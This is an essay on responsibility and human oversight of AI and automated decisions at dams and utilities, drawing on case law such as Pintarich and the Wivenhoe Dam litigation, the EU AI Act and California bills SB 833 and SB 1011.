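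3. For some of its actions, then, no person has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.
4. The machine itself is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for those actions.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The usual reply to the first premise is that people can be responsible for an outcome they couldn't control when it happened, if they controlled an earlier choice that led to it. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it hits someone, but he is to blame because he chose to drive. Similarly, managers who install a gate controller they can't predict know that it will sometimes open the wrong gate, even if they don't know which gate or when. They are answerable for installing it and for the limits they set. Its designers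 are answerable for how they tested it and what they told the buyer, and the buyer is answerable for choosing it for that river.

The second premise is also weaker for many planning and forecasting tools than for the machines Matthias had in mind, which keep learning as they operate. A flood model whose training ended before release may still surprise people, but engineers can test that exact version on past storms before they rely on it.

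The reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose a vendor tests a model properly, a weather service changes the format of its rainfall data for good reasons, and a utility installs an update as instructed. Together these steps cause the model to miss a flood, although nobody was careless. Legislators can still close the gap in legal liability by making the dam's owner pay without proof of fault. Nobody would be to blame, but that may be the right answer, as it would be if a gate failed because of a flaw in the steel that no inspection could have found. Residents would still be entitled to an explanation, so someone has to be able to work out what happened.

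### Tracking and tracing at a dam

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for keeping people responsible in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

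An engineer might approve a release from a dam because AI software recommends it. If a hundred people are camping on a gravel bank downstream, she has a strong reason to delay the release until someone has moved them. The arrangement fails the tracking condition if their presence doesn't affect the decision because the software has no data about them and she has no way to hear of them. It comes closer to meeting the condition if a park ranger can phone her and she can keep the gates closed.

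Tracking resembles the sole-basis test, since both depend on what would happen if circumstances were different, but tracking also requires the decision to change for the right reasons. An engineer who blocks a release to protect her brother's boat keeps the AI output from being the sole basis of the decision but makes the dam less responsive to the reasons that matter. An automatic system can meet the tracking condition with nobody at the controls if engineers have set limits that keep the gates shut whenever a sensor detects people on the bank.

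Tracing responsibility for a decision depends on who understands what. Suppose the vendor knows that the software does badly when the soil is already saturated, but has never studied the valley. The engineer knows that the valley's soil is saturated every February, but nobody has told her about the software's weakness. Her manager, who bought the software because it was cheap, knows neither fact. The engineer's name is on the release, but nobody in the chain understands what the software is likely to do there in February. The vendor and the engineer could fix that by talking for an hour.

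Neither condition settles whose reasons should count. Farmers below the dam may want an early release to make room for a storm, while the city that gets its drinking water from the reservoir may want none. The dam could be operated to fit either group's reasons perfectly. Choosing between them takes democratic authority, which the engineer has only if someone with the power to set those priorities has set them.

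### Blame without control

Naming a responsible person can also be unfair to that person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve.

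Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green, who wrote in 2022 that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". An agency can avoid accountability by blaming the reviewer who approved the output.

Suppose software sends an engineer 120 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and each takes ten minutes to check properly. She can check 48. If her manager expects her to sign all 120, she will sign at least 72 without a proper check. If one of those causes a flood, the record will show her name, although the manager who set her workload had more control over whether anyone would catch the mistake.

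To answer Elish's objection, the utility would have to let the engineer leave those 72 unsigned, and refuse or delay a release without first persuading her manager. Besides the independent readings that any dam supervisor needs, she would need training in the software's known failures and a colleague she could call for a second opinion. The utility would also have to tolerate reasonable refusals that turn out badly. If she can be disciplined for wrongly overriding the software, but nobody is disciplined for wrongly following it, she has a strong personal reason to follow it.

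A utility that can't provide these things could still ask her to sign for each recommendation, but only to record that she received it. The utility should then name the manager who chose this arrangement as the person responsible for it.

### Advice and judgement in public law

Courts in common-law countries, including England and Australia, have long barred officials from letting others decide for them. If legislation gives an official a discretion, she has to exercise it herself or through someone the law allows to act for her. She may agree with her advisers every time, as long as she doesn't treat their advice as binding, and she may follow a general policy, as long as she is willing to consider exceptions.

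In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, an English case from 1970, a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse permission in such areas unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, and it did not need to find that he was wrong about the farmland.

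A council with a legal discretion over flood spending would run a similar risk if it always funded the schemes that software ranked highest and refused to consider others. A good ranking would not be a defence, just as the agriculture minister's knowledge of farming was not one in *Lavender*. The council could still fund the whole list if its members had considered whether to depart from it.

The rule applies to discretion that legislation gives to public officials, so it may not cover a private utility. Legislation can also authorise another person or a computer to decide. The rule is hard to enforce because an official who considered the advice and one who deferred to it can send the same letter.

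### An automated letter from the Australian tax office

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, was decided on the basis of what an official was thinking. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer entered some details into a computer template and did not read the letter it generated before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which included estimated interest. Pintarich's bank lent him money based on the letter, and he paid on time. The office later told him that it had issued the letter in error, and refused to cancel most of the interest.

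All three judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The letter therefore appeared to announce a decision that the office had not made. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

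Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, receives a faulty version from the typist and signs it without checking. In his view, officials could not disown such a letter merely by saying they had meant something else. He also doubted that these cases would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work. He pointed out that Australian legislation on business names already allows computer programs to make decisions that count as an agency's own.

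Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 because it had insufficient prospects of success. The majority's ruling therefore stands, though the majority described their test as a general one that might not suit every issue. The template was also ordinary software, not AI.

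In this case, the majority's test protected the agency from the consequences of its officer's failure to read a letter, although the test might seem to support the no-sole-delegation principle because it makes human thought essential to a decision. Suppose a council's AI system tells a homeowner in writing that the council will buy her flood-prone house, and she pays a deposit on another. On the majority's reasoning, the council might avoid its promise by proving that no official had considered her case. She might have other claims, such as breach of contract. The court did not consider a contract argument in this case because Pintarich raised it too late.

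Kerr's approach gives the council a better reason to read its letters, and it need not make every automated decision valid. A court could treat the letter as a decision, which the council couldn't simply ignore, but still set it aside if the law required an official's judgement and nobody exercised any. Kerr noted that the tax office might have argued that its letter was an invalid decision, but it argued instead that there was no decision at all.

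### The Wivenhoe Dam litigation

Court cases over the January 2011 flood operations at Wivenhoe Dam, near Brisbane, closely examined how engineers had used forecasts and an operating manual. Four flood engineers, working without AI, were running Wivenhoe and a smaller dam upstream. After extreme rain, they had to release large volumes of water to stop Wivenhoe from failing. Those releases made up 39% to 51% of the peak flow at Moggill, a measuring point just upstream of the city.

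Rodriguez & Sons, which owned a flooded sports shop, sued in New South Wales on behalf of more than 6,000 people and businesses. The courts there applied Queensland's law of negligence. In November 2019 the trial judge found that the engineers had been negligent. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019), the manual required them to use rainfall forecasts when choosing a strategy, and to put the safety of the dam and the city ahead of keeping rural bridges open. The judge found that they had failed to do so, which forced them to make much larger releases later. He called this "systemic failures to apply the Manual that they had drafted", rather than reasonable mistakes in the heat of the moment.

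The judge held the engineers' employers liable for the engineers' conduct. He assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, which owned the dams, 30% to SunWater, which employed the senior engineer, and 20% to the State of Queensland. SunWater and the State then settled, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2021, according to Maurice Blackburn, the claimants' law firm. Seqwater appealed and won.

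In *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the New South Wales Court of Appeal applied a Queensland rule that protects public authorities, which the trial judge had thought did not apply. Under that rule, Seqwater was liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with its functions could properly consider it reasonable. This is much harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care.

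The appeal judges also disagreed with the trial judge about how to predict the lake's level. The manual gave priority to the bridges if engineers expected the level to stay below 68.5 metres. Above that, they had to give more weight to flooding in the city, and above 74 metres the safety of the dam came first. The trial judge held that engineers had to predict the level as if they would release no water, and most of his findings of negligence depended on this assumption. The appeal judges held that engineers could take into account the water they were releasing.

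One of the appeal court's examples shows how much a predicted lake level depends on whether releases are included. The lake is full for water-supply purposes at 67 metres, with the space above reserved for floods. From that level, an inflow of about 171,000 megalitres over four days would raise it to 68.5 metres if the gates stayed shut. But a release of 380 cubic metres a second would remove about 131,000 megalitres in that time, so the lake would rise by less than half a metre. The same rainfall forecast could therefore point to two different priorities. An AI tool that displayed only a predicted lake level would rely on one of these assumptions about releases, and an engineer would need to know which.

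The appeal judges held that the engineers had to consider forecast rain as well as rain that had already fallen. But the manual left room for professional judgement and did not itself create legally enforceable standards, so the court asked whether the engineers had acted on a reading of it that was reasonably open to them.

Terry Malone, the engineer on duty on 9 January, conceded under cross-examination that the only reasonable decision by 11 that morning was to increase releases. The appeal judges accepted that his concession reflected what he knew at the time, and said he should have changed strategy before the engineers met that afternoon. But they noted that he was following a strategy set by the senior engineer, who was in charge, and held that waiting for the meeting was not unreasonable enough to make Seqwater liable.

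They also warned against hindsight. On 7 January, and for most of 9 January, it was not clear that the city would flood. Urban flooding begins when the flow at Moggill exceeds about 4,000 cubic metres a second. Rivers that join below the dam would have pushed the flow above 5,000 even if Wivenhoe had released nothing, although the actual peak was 10,700.

Green Career's *Court rejects dam appeal* reports that the High Court declined to hear the claimants' challenge to the appeal ruling. Seqwater was therefore not liable, but its engineers had still explained their decisions at length in logs, reports and oral evidence. An organisation can have a duty to explain a decision even when it is not liable for it.

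The case is also relevant to the argument that responsibility disappears when many people contribute to a decision. Seqwater objected that the trial judge had blamed the losses on a series of breaches by different engineers. The appeal judges rejected that objection and thought it artificial to divide the operation into shifts, because the engineers had worked together. On that basis, each engineer would have been liable for every breach.

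If Malone had been following AI software instead of a senior colleague, Seqwater would probably have made a similar defence. A court might accept it if other dam operators relied on the same software, since the Queensland rule depends on what such an authority could properly consider reasonable. But Malone had suggested that the engineers discuss the senior engineer's strategy, and he was able to question it at a meeting. An engineer who follows software may have nobody to raise her doubts with, so a court would have more reason to ask why her employer left her in that position.

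### Whether AI can have an expert's standing

Cross-examination is one way institutions hold experts to account. Billi and Labraña (2025), in *Is AI a functional equivalent to expertise in organizations and decision-making?*, argue that AI cannot fully replace human experts in climate decisions, partly because it stands outside such institutions. Experts can justify their advice and say where their knowledge ends, and professional bodies and employers can hold them responsible for it. Billi and Labraña argue that people still need to interpret AI outputs and make them legitimate. Their argument is theoretical, based on the sociology of organisations, and they did not run an experiment comparing experts with AI. They accept that AI is better at fast decisions involving a lot of data, and recommend combining it with human expertise.

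The claim about justification is only partly convincing. Billi and Labraña concede that experts often rely on intuition they can't easily explain. But they argue that people can test and train human intuition and predict who will be good at a task, whereas AIs have no clear attributes that show in advance what each will be good at. This is too pessimistic about weather models, since tests have shown which ones forecast record heat well and how far to trust their probabilities. The worry is more justified in unfamiliar conditions, as when FourCastNet had to forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

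If a utility has kept the model and its data, investigators can also rerun it on the data from the night of the flood, with one rainfall reading changed, and see whether the recommendation changes. They can't test an engineer's decision this way, because nobody could put Malone back in the control room at 11 a.m. on 9 January with a different forecast. A chatbot's written explanation is less useful than a rerun, since it may sound persuasive without describing how the model reached its answer. People also invent reasons afterwards, so a public body should rely on reasons that others can check against the evidence, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

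Billi and Labraña's argument about responsibility is stronger. Software can't lose a professional licence, feel remorse or face voters. Seqwater isn't human either, but a court could have ordered it to pay damages, and it had assets and people who could explain and change what it did. Legislators could give an AI system a legal identity and a compensation fund, but someone would have to pay into the fund, much as they would for insurance. The flooded shopkeeper might get her money, but there would still be nobody to blame or vote out.

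An accurate AI forecast still deserves as much weight as evidence. A river gauge can't justify itself or bear responsibility, yet engineers may sensibly trust it over an experienced colleague's guess because they know how accurate it is and who maintains it. They could come to trust a well-tested forecasting model for the same reasons. But when software recommends flooding the bridges to protect the city, that recommendation also involves weighing one group's losses against another's. The people who lose their road need someone with the authority to make that choice, who can defend it to them and change it next time.

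## Whether human approval should be required by law

An engineer who approves a release from a dam can explain the decision to the people whose road it floods. Few laws written for AI would stop her employer from dropping the approval step to avoid paying her salary and letting software open the gates. According to Mondaq (2026), no American state's utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations by August 2026, and only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. An EU law will cover some infrastructure from December 2027. California's legislature considered two bills on the subject and passed neither.

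### What makes a requirement binding

A safeguard is binding if someone is legally required to apply it and faces a penalty for failing to. The law therefore has to specify who has the duty, what triggers it, how they prove they complied, and what the penalty is.

"Humans should review high-risk AI decisions" doesn't specify who is responsible for the review, which decisions count as high-risk, what records to keep or what the penalty is. A binding version might require a dam's owner to have a qualified engineer approve any software-recommended release above 500 cubic metres a second, to keep a record of the readings the engineer checked, and to pay up to €1 million for each such release made without approval. If the rule didn't name the owner, the owner and the software vendor could each claim that the other was responsible, and without a figure for the release, the owner could decide that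 none was large enough to count.

The size of the fine matters because inspectors can't check everyone. Suppose that each year reviewing AI outputs costs a utility €1 million and inspectors visit one utility in 50. A utility that cared only about money would comply if the fine were above €50 million. Managers also care about safety and their reputations, so smaller fines can work, but some companies will treat a very small fine as a cost of doing business.

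A rule can have all four parts and still require the wrong thing, such as a signature from someone who has checked nothing.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for human oversight between two organisations. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the developer, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As Bauer summarises the article, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system (the deployer) must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority to do it.

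Neither article requires a person to approve each output. The Act does so only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A water company could therefore comply by having an operator who can stop its software but doesn't approve each action. But the operator must have real power. According to Bauer, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a system stays in the high-risk class if the person added to it can't in fact overturn its output.

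These duties apply to infrastructure mainly through one entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. As adopted, the entry covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not mention flood defences or sewers. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure.

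A tool that ranks sites for sea walls probably falls outside the entry, so it probably would not be high-risk. It arguably fits the second half of the definition, because ranking a site too low could endanger people. But flood defence is not on the list, the tool is not a component of anything in operation, and the recital refers to systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. The last two objections would apply even to a tool that chose which town gets a new water main, although that choice may affect more people than a pressure sensor does. By contrast, software that decides which flooded street gets a rescue crew first would be high-risk, because another entry covers AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services.

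The Act allows fines for breaches of Articles 14 and 26 of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A company would need a turnover of about €1.7 billion before its maximum fine reached the €50 million in the example above. Each member state decides how far to fine its public authorities, so a city that runs its own waterworks might face no fine. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but that right doesn't cover the AI systems listed under infrastructure.

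The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. (The proposal to revise Article 22 of the GDPR is separate.)

### California's SB 833

SB 833 came much closer to requiring human approval. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2025 as a short statement of intent. By March it required any state agency in charge of critical infrastructure to have a human monitor its AI in real time and review and approve "any plan or action" the AI proposed before anyone carried it out. His office's *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI* claimed the bill would be the first such law in the country. The Senate passed it 37–0 in June, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025).

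The word "plan" meant the bill could have covered some planning tools as well as control systems. But it applied only to state agencies. The state department that runs Oroville Dam would have needed a person to approve its software's proposals, while private utilities and city councils would not.

In early July, McNerney added a duty to report serious AI incidents, within four hours if the danger was continuing. The duty applied to any entity whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure, including private companies. TechNet, a technology industry group, led the opposition, arguing that reports could expose confidential information and that companies might have to file them before they understood what had gone wrong. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), McNerney agreed to remove the reporting system, partly because it might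 conflict with other bills.

That amendment also removed the bill's only penalty, a fine of up to $500 for each week that a report was overdue. The fine was small, since a company that hid an incident for a year would have owed at most about $26,000. But without it, an agency that ignored the duty to approve AI actions faced no specific sanction, though someone might still have asked a court to order the agency to comply.

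Another July amendment weakened the approval duty itself. The March text exempted only existing systems critical to infrastructure, and only if oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. Under the July text, an agency's own oversight staff could replace approval with periodic review if they found approval "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system". Approval always interrupts software designed to act by itself, so an agency could have used this exception for the systems that most needed a check. The committee defended the exception as necessary flexibility. Some was needed, since nobody can approve an action that has to happen within two seconds, but the exception also covered irreversible decisions that allow hours for review.

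The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that the bill might cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that. In August 2025, the committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it holds bills with significant costs. On 13 August 2026, it held the bill in committee, which stopped it from going further, and the legislative record doesn't include a reason.

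### California's SB 1011

By then McNerney had already tried again with a bill covering AI in electricity and gas networks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). SB 1011, as introduced in February 2026, required utilities to let qualified staff override automated systems used to map, design, operate or maintain those networks, which would have included much planning. Before using a high-risk system in live operations, a utility would have had to file a safety plan and run the system in a staging mode. It would also have had to report certain incidents within 24 hours, such as when the system contributed to an outage affecting more than 500 customers.

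Later amendments replaced most of these rules with a requirement that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) write standards by 1 January 2028. Senate analysts expected the added flexibility to reduce the state's costs. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the standards would have had to include human approval for some uses of AI, and private utilities would have filed plans showing how they complied. The CPUC could have demanded their records and prohibited a model that made service less safe, reliable or affordable. Violating a CPUC order is already a crime.

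SB 1011 had stronger sanctions than SB 833, but the duty it imposed depended on standards nobody had written. The bill also didn't define the terms that triggered human approval, such as "safety sensitive".

On 28 May 2026, the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), which gives no reason. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so either idea would need a new bill.

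| | EU AI Act | SB 833, July 2025 text | SB 1011, May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | State agencies | The CPUC, then utilities |
| What triggers it | Use as a safety component in listed infrastructure | Use of AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure | Use that is high-risk, safety-sensitive or operationally significant |
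| Proof of compliance | Technical documents and logs | The agency's own annual assessment | A plan filed with the CPUC, which can demand records |
| Sanction | Fines, though not always for public bodies | None specified | A ban on the model, and existing penalties for violating CPUC orders |
| Approval of each action | Not required for infrastructure | Required, unless the agency's staff find it too disruptive | Left largely to the CPUC |
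| Status | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | Held in committee | Inactive |

The failure of both bills is weak evidence against a legal duty of human approval. California's law on AI in dismissals, which McNerney also wrote, was enacted on the second attempt. The governor vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, and McNerney changed it to require employers to notify workers after using the software instead of before, according to the National Law Review's *California’s AI-in-the-Workplace Legislative Blitz* (2026). The law was one of several limits on workplace AI that the governor signed in 2026, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026).

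### The case for a duty

The argument for requiring human approval runs as follows:

1. Errors in high-stakes decisions about climate risk and infrastructure can do grave harm.
2. Organisations that review AI outputs voluntarily will cut back when they are short of time or money.
3. Competent review reduces the expected harm.
4. A law can define the duty clearly enough to enforce it.
5. No cheaper rule would reduce the harm as much.
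6. The law should therefore require human approval of these decisions.

McNerney says in the Senate analysis that unchecked AI could cause catastrophic equipment failures and cut off power to thousands of people. The analysis cites no such accident at a California utility, so his claim is a prediction. But AI could cause grave harm even if it hasn't yet. If a wrong gate setting at a dam can drown people, it can do so whether an engineer or software chose it. This risk supports a legal requirement for human approval of dam releases much more than of the thousands of minor adjustments that utilities make every day.

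Six unions sponsored SB 1011, and the bill protected jobs as well as the public. The original text required 180 days' notice before AI materially changed people's work, and barred certain layoffs until a utility had exhausted retraining and redeployment. Opponents could reasonably suspect that the unions wanted human review partly because it employs their members. That motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong. The workers who maintain a gas network know things about it that aren't in its records, and they would have to run it by hand if the software failed.

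The two aims can still conflict. If a test showed that human review made a gas-leak model's results less accurate, the public would be safer without the review, but the reviewers' union might object. A law could avoid much of this conflict by setting standards for review separately from protections for reviewers. Staff could then move from checking leak alerts to inspecting pipes without losing their jobs.

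### Whether organisations would review AI anyway

A legal duty changes little if everyone already does what it requires. CAL FIRE, California's state fire service, told the Appropriations Committee that it already uses human oversight for its AI tools. Dublin's council promised to review every flood alert without being legally required to, and Diablo Canyon's operator chose to keep its search tool away from the plant's controls.

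Union leaders doubt that such choices are reliable. In the Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom* (2026), Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labour federation, said that people often tell unions to "work it out" with businesses, but that employers who want no safeguards won't agree to any. She was arguing for rules on layoffs, dismissals and surveillance, where an employer can gain at its workers' expense. A utility has more reason to prevent a failure at its own dam, because it may have to pay for the damage.

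That incentive is weaker when the harm is rare or falls on others. Suppose that review costs a utility $500,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a $1 billion flood from 0.2% to 0.1%. Review then prevents an average of $1 million of damage a year, so it is worth having. But if the utility would pay for only 40% of the damage, review saves it only $400,000 a year, which gives it a financial reason to stop reviewing. After ten years without a flood, its managers may also conclude that the reviewers have done nothing.

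Nobody has measured how often utilities abandon voluntary review, so the premise that they will abandon it rests more on their incentives than on evidence. The same incentives apply to review that the law requires. A manager who would have cut an engineer's job may instead keep her and double her workload. A legal duty to review therefore also needs to ensure that reviewers have enough time and information.

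### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green challenged such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people often can't do. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who checks it instead of asking whether it should use the software at all.

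Suppose a city's existing method for choosing flood defences makes 25 serious errors. A new AI tool would make 50, and an engineer reviewing its output would catch 20, leaving 30. That is better than the tool alone but worse than the existing method. If the council buys the tool because an engineer will review its output, the promise of review has left the city worse off.

Whether a legal duty does more harm than good in this example depends on what the council would have done without one. Let p be the chance that it would have refused to buy the tool. Without the duty, the expected number of errors is 25p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 25p. With the duty, the council buys the tool and the expected number is 30, so the duty reduces expected errors if p is below 80%. If the engineer catches only five of the 50 errors, that threshold falls to 20%. Green's objection is therefore strongest where review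 is weak, and experiments show that reviewers' performance varies widely from task to task.

Green's survey does not show how often oversight rules have led agencies to adopt bad systems. His argument still gives lawmakers a good reason to make an agency show that a system is good enough to use before relying on a person to correct its remaining errors. Lawmakers could also specify that the presence of a reviewer is not evidence that the software works, and that managers who chose the software cannot use it as a defence if the reviewer had little control over the result.

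### Which systems the duty would cover

The California Chamber of Commerce complains that SB 1011 would cover decades-old control systems. Whether it would depends on how a regulator reads the definition of an AI model, which requires a system to infer its outputs from its input. A regulator might say that a simple controller falls outside this definition because it only follows instructions, but a court could disagree, so a utility would still face legal risk.

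The bill partly addressed this by requiring human approval only for important uses. But utilities still had to disclose the types of AI model they use, so the broad definition could have created a lot of paperwork. The terms that triggered the approval requirement were also vague, which left utilities unsure which systems needed it.

Limiting the law to systems that learn from data would exclude most old controllers. It would also target a risk of learned models, which may fail in unfamiliar conditions without any warning in their ordinary performance. But it would also exclude a conventional program that opens the same dam gate and could cause the same flood. Vendors might also be encouraged to dispute whether their products learn from data.

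A better trigger would be based on the decision being made. For example, a law could apply to any water release large enough to flood homes, if software recommends it and a person has at least 30 minutes to consider it. That would cover both old and new software, and would exclude protective relays without anyone having to decide whether they are intelligent. But someone would have to write separate triggers for evacuations, power cuts and sea walls. SB 1011 left that work to the CPUC, which might do it better than a legislature if it had the expertise.

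### Proving that a review was real

An inspector can easily check whether a utility has appointed and trained a reviewer. Bauer, who runs a compliance company, argues that such procedures are a poor guide to whether the reviewer can correct the system. An AI output doesn't show whether a capable person has reviewed it.

Self-reporting has its own problems. The privacy committee's analysis of SB 833, in CalMatters' copy, cites a survey in which California's technology department asked 204 state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems. All 198 that replied said they used none. A legislature that relied on the survey would have concluded that it had nothing to regulate, but the committee's staff found the result hard to reconcile with the extensive use of AI in agencies that help to run infrastructure. The definition of "high-risk" may explain part of the result, because the Senate's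 analysis of existing law lists housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples, but not infrastructure.

The regulator could test reviewers more directly by planting errors in their workload, as a city could do with its own engineers. To pass, a utility would have to give its reviewers enough time and information to catch the errors. The tests would need to be unannounced, because a utility that knew the date could add staff that week. The regulator would also have to plant correct recommendations that look suspicious, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting almost everything.

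Testing a sample works for flood alerts and pipe inspections, where there are many similar outputs, but a council that chooses one sea wall in 30 years provides no sample. The law could instead require the council to publish its reasons, including the options it rejected and the evidence it obtained outside the software. A resident could then challenge a particular claim, though she still couldn't prove that the council would have changed its mind.

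A legislature can therefore write an enforceable duty, but the duty would vary with the decision. None of the three texts requires testing how many errors reviewers catch.

### Harm from delay

Requiring approval delays the response even when there is time for it. A ten-minute check of a flood alert that arrives 13 hours ahead uses up about 1% of the warning time, which is usually worthwhile to avoid a needless evacuation. But a wildfire may spread beyond the first crew's control during a ten-minute check, so emergency staff could send one fire engine immediately and have a person approve anything larger.

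Rules can also delay the use of good systems. California's utilities report early success with AI that helps to prevent fires. Suppose that a new tool would prevent 12 fires a year and that the law requires six months of staging, during which nobody acts on its output. The delay would allow an average of six fires that the tool would have prevented. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the tool has a serious flaw, which staging would reveal but which would otherwise cause 100 extra fires before anyone noticed. The delay would then prevent ten fires on average. It prevents more fires than it allows if the chance of such a flaw is above 6%.

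Nobody will know that chance precisely, but a regulator can reduce the harm from waiting by letting a utility act on the tool's warnings during staging while continuing all its existing inspections. The tool could then prevent some fires immediately, and a missed warning would do less damage because crews would still visit the line. The utility would have to pay for both the tool and the full inspections for six months.

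### Public utilities and duplicate rules

The Southern California Public Power Authority, which represents publicly owned utilities, objected that SB 1011 would make its members write AI policies even if they used no AI or already had a policy. It also argued that requiring these policies to match the CPUC's standards would extend the commission's power over utilities that answer to locally elected officials.

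Its complaint about unnecessary paperwork is easy to address. The duty could start only when a utility uses a covered system, and an existing policy could count if it meets the minimum requirements. Private utilities could also be spared some duplicate reporting. They already have to tell the CPUC about some serious incidents within two hours during working hours, or four hours outside them, so the original bill's 24-hour report would sometimes have covered the same event. A single report with extra questions about AI would be enough.

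The objection about local control is harder to answer, because elected officials have the authority to decide how much their residents should pay for reliability, and a state commission may know less about the town. But people downstream can't vote in the town's elections, and neither can people in the next city, whose power may fail because of a mistake on a shared network. Local officials may also have no engineer who understands the software. The state could set minimum safeguards against harms that cross the town's boundary and leave other choices to local officials, as it might with the design of a dam.

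### Rules that don't require approval of each decision

A performance standard tells an operator what to achieve and lets it choose the method. American electricity generators already have mandatory reliability standards, and even unintentional violations can lead to substantial penalties, according to an article on Mondaq. A generator that expects to pay for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to find the best way to prevent them, whether or not that involves human approval. The article leaves open whether a violation caused by AI would bring the same enforcement as one caused by a person. Regulators could settle that question without creating a new duty to review AI outputs.

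Performance standards suit results that are frequent and easy to measure, such as voltage or the number of outages. They are much less useful for sea walls. If a wall turns out to be too low after 40 years, the officials who chose it may be dead, and the taxpayers whose homes have just flooded would pay any fine.

Liability for damage has a similar weakness. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put a new product liability directive into national law. Bauer notes that the directive can help claimants who would otherwise struggle to prove a defect because the technology is complex. That may encourage vendors to test their software. The directive does less to prevent a bad decision by a city that used sound software carelessly, because the claim concerns the product. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

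Regulators could instead approve a system before anyone uses it, as the safety plans in the original SB 1011 would have allowed to some extent. This can take much less time than local review when many places share a tool. If 200 cities each spend 100 hours checking its output, they spend 20,000 hours in total, and each may miss a flaw that would be obvious if they compared results. A central team might find it in 2,000 hours. But the team won't know that one city's main drain collapsed last week, and its approval may no longer be valid after the vendor updates the model.

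Sen. Jerry McNerney's office also described a voluntary version in another of his bills. AI developers that met certain safety standards could have received certification and some legal protection, and would have lost the certificate if they stopped meeting the standards. This gives developers a reason to take part without forcing them to. However, the legal protection could reduce flood victims' chances of compensation if the certifiers made a mistake, and the developers with the most to hide could choose not to take part.

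Mandatory limits and a fallback are the best substitute for human approval where equipment acts too fast for people to review each action. A law could require a utility to set maximum flows and voltages, test them, and keep a way to run the system without AI. CISA and its partners already recommend much of this, so a legislature would mainly be requiring utilities to prove they comply and penalising those that don't. The rule would add little work to each decision because the equipment applies the limits automatically. It would not address planning errors, such as a tool recommending the wrong neighbourhood.

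For planning tools, Green's alternative is more promising. He proposed institutional oversight, under which an agency must justify its use of an algorithm, show evidence that any human oversight will work, and get approval through a public, democratic process before adopting it. A city would then have to consider whether it should use the tool for this purpose at all, which a later reviewer rarely gets to ask. The evidence would take time and money to produce, so small cities might need to share it. Approving the tool also wouldn't settle whether a particular wall is in the right place.

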